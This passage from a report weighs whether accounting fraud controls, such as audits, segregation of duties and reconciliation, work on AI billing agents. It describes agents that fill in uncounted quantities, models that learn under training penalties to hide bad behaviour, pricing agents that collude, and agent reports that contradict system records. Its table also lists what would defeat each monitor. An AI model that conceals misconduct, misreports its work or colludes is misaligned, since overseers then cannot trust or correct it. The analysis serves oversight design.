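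Penalties in training can also backfire. Anderson warns that adding an AI grader won't solve the problem if the bad behaviour still earns a high reward, because models may learn to do it less visibly. If a company rewards agents for cleared bills and penalises copied quantities only when it finds them, the agents may learn to copy in ways that are harder to find.

Leniency fits agent chains even less well. Idowu and colleagues describe a design by Banerjee that adapts the race to confess to pricing agents by guaranteeing the revenue of the first agent to cut its price if the others then cut theirs to punish it. But an agent that copied a quantity has no partner to betray and may not be aware that it did anything wrong.

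Reducing the penalty for telling the truth is one part of leniency that is still useful. A receiving form could accept "not counted" as a complete answer, and the company could leave such answers out of the agent's performance score. The agent would then have less reason to fill in a number, and the bill would go to someone who can do the count.

Fines and contract terms can still apply to people and companies. If a supplier's agent submits false bills, the buyer can penalise the supplier, which can't escape the penalty by renaming its agent. Managers can also be held responsible for the targets they set.

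### Verdicts

| Control | Agent version | Evidence from agents | What would defeat it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | Separate permissions and information for each agent | Jing blocked most harmful actions but refused 11.1% of harmless tasks | Agents that can approve their own requests through others | Carries over if the limits are outside the model |
| Tips from agents | An internal channel for reports | Reporting ranged from 0% to 97% in Ozer and colleagues' experiment | Nothing visible to report, false reports, training that never rewards reporting | Unreliable |
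| Tips from outsiders | Questions to suppliers, customers and the department that ordered | None directly | An agent that reads and closes the complaints | Should carry over well |
| Management review | A person on a sample of bills, a different model on the rest | Mixed results for different models, and biased labels from related ones | A reviewer that sees only the matched documents | Partly carries over |
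| Surprise audits | Random replay from original documents | Announced monitoring had little effect in two experiments | An updated model, or originals that lack the missing fact | Promising for detection, weak for deterrence |
| Reconciliation | Confirmation from a source that no agent can write to | *Agents of Chaos* found that agents' reports contradicted the system | An agent that retypes the figure, or a source that doesn't bear on it | Carries over best |
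| Rotation | A different model, with old examples removed | Only indirect, from pricing agents | A restart of the same model, or a shared weakness | Weak unless the model changes |
| Data monitoring | Complete logs that record the source of each figure | AI investigators covered up to 51% of findings | Lost records, or a fault that all agents share | Carries over, with better data but harder interpretation |
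| Behavioural warning signs | Measures of conduct, or probes of internal activity | Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaks in a simulation | An error that involves no pressure or decision | Mostly doesn't carry over |
| Sanctions | Fewer permissions, removal, penalties in training | Penalties reduced collusion among simulated rivals | A replacement on the same model, or concealed misconduct | Removal carries over, deterrence mostly doesn't |
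| Leniency | No penalty for answering "not counted" | None for billing | A target that rewards completed forms | Only in this altered form |
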